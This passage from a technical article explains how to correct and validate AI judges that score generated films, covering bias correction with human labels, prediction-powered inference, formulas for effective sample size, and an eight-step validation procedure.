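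Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with two small language models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting their results with shared error rates widened those gaps to 33 and 22 points. Both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones than Qwen's. For one judge, a + b − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by a number that small greatly magnifies any mistake.

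### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

The values of a and b have to come from human labels, so a developer might ask whether to use those labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways to combine them with the judge's verdicts. One models the judge's error rates, as in the correction above. The other, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's average error directly:

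estimate = judge's pass rate on all films + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the labelled films

Suppose the judge passes 65% of all films. On 100 films that people also labelled, it passes 66 and people pass 61. The estimated share of all films that people would pass is then 65% + (61% − 66%) = 60%. PPI++, a refinement of this method, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

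The next table compares the methods for the judge above on 1,000 films, 100 of which have human labels. The true rate is 60%. The margins give approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Expected estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 65% | ±3.0 points |
| Human labels only | 60% | ±9.6 |
| Correction with estimated error rates | 60% | ±8.9 |
| PPI++ | 60% | ±6.6 |

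The uncorrected interval, 62% to 68%, is the narrowest but excludes the true value. Correcting for estimated error rates barely improves on using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found that for seven judges on chatbot comparisons, the correction would have been less precise than the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, it was more precise for one judge.

PPI++ does better here, but it needs the labelled films to be a random sample of the films being judged. If the developer reused 100 labels from an older batch in which only 40% of films were good, the judge would pass about 50% of that batch. The simple version would then subtract 10 points from the new batch's pass rate and give 55%. The correction with error rates would still give 60% if those rates had not changed. When comparing generators, it is safest to label a fresh random sample from each. In Fiedler's biology test,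 PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much the judge's verdicts add:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human labels, N is the total number of films, and ρ is the correlation between judge and human labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.59, so 100 human labels are worth about 215. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2. By this rule, the *Sci-VBench* judge is worth using for prompt-following (0.55) and scientific correctness (0.51), but its use for consistency (0.30) is doubtful.

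The correction is needed even when agreement is high. Arawjo simulated experiments in which two systems were equally good and counted how often a statistical test on uncorrected verdicts found a difference. On rating scales, the risk of such a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because a precise judge has little random error to mask a small bias towards one system. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 the test could still find a false difference 37% of the time.

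Most of these methods also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends them to rankings where the choice of each new comparison depends on earlier results, so a developer can focus labeling on the closest pairs.

Agreement with a second judge is a poor substitute for human labels. Han and Kim found that Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached the same conclusion as the human voters on 22 of 23 pairs of systems, and both made the same mistake on the remaining pair. Requiring a third judge, Luna, to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's errors but left only eight pairs with a conclusion. Without the human votes, a developer could not have known that Luna was the poor judge.

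### A validation procedure

Suppose a developer wants to use an agentic judge on films like the one about the red coat.

1. Decide what the judge is for and how accurate it has to be before looking at any results. Han and Kim froze their prompt, hypotheses and analysis code in advance and recorded later changes. If the purpose is to rank generators, the test should include some of similar quality.

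2. Collect human labels for each criterion, on films drawn at random from each generator. Arawjo advises at least 30 labels for each system and measure, and a separate set of films for adjusting the judge's prompt. At least two people should label some of the films independently, to measure human agreement. Thirty labels are too few for rare faults. If the coat changes colour in 5% of films, 30 films will contain only one or two examples.

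3. Repeat each verdict with identical inputs. Zhang and colleagues, whose study of judges as reward sources also compared batched and separate calls, asked for every verdict five times. They also checked whether it survived a change from strict to lenient instructions. Unstable verdicts show which criteria need clearer wording. In their tests, scores from 0 to 10 were more stable than yes-or-no verdicts in seven of eight settings without being consistently more accurate.

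4. Reorder the inputs. Swapping two films or shuffling the criteria should not change a verdict. Passing this test isn't enough, since Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent than Haiku when Han and Kim swapped the answers (89% against 83%) but ranked the systems less accurately. Shuffling the shots of a film, on the other hand, should lower its score for plot. If the score stays the same, the judge is probably not using the order of events.

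5. Plant faults in good films, for example by recolouring the coat in shot nine, removing a scene or shifting the sound by half a second. Make harmless edits to other copies to measure false alarms. If the judge catches 18 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is still about 70% to 97%. Planted faults may also be easier to see than a generator's own mistakes, so a good result here doesn't replace the human labels.

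6. Check the tool readings themselves. Mark the cuts by hand in some films and count how many the shot detector misses or invents, then rerun the judge with the corrected list to see which verdicts change. Yan and colleagues did something similar for *WorldCast*, where an agent selects the frames that the judge sees. Three people chose frames from 100 videos, and the judge's scores for their frames correlated at 0.95 with its scores for the agent's. The visual-quality tools in *Sci-VBench* would have failed such a check. Across 16 generators, their average scores had a correlation of only 0.02 with the experts' scores for visual quality.

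7. Run the single-pass baselines for a fair comparison, on the same backbone, and compare them with the agentic judge on the human labels and the planted faults. If a single pass does as well, the developer can save the cost of the agent.

8. Test the judge in its actual use, and label new films whenever the judge model or the generators change. Zhang and colleagues found that more accurate verdicts did not always train better models. Scores from 0 to 10 produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons with yes-or-no verdicts, apparently because they separated answers that would otherwise have received the same reward. A developer who uses a judge for training should therefore also ask people to rate the films that the trained generator makes.
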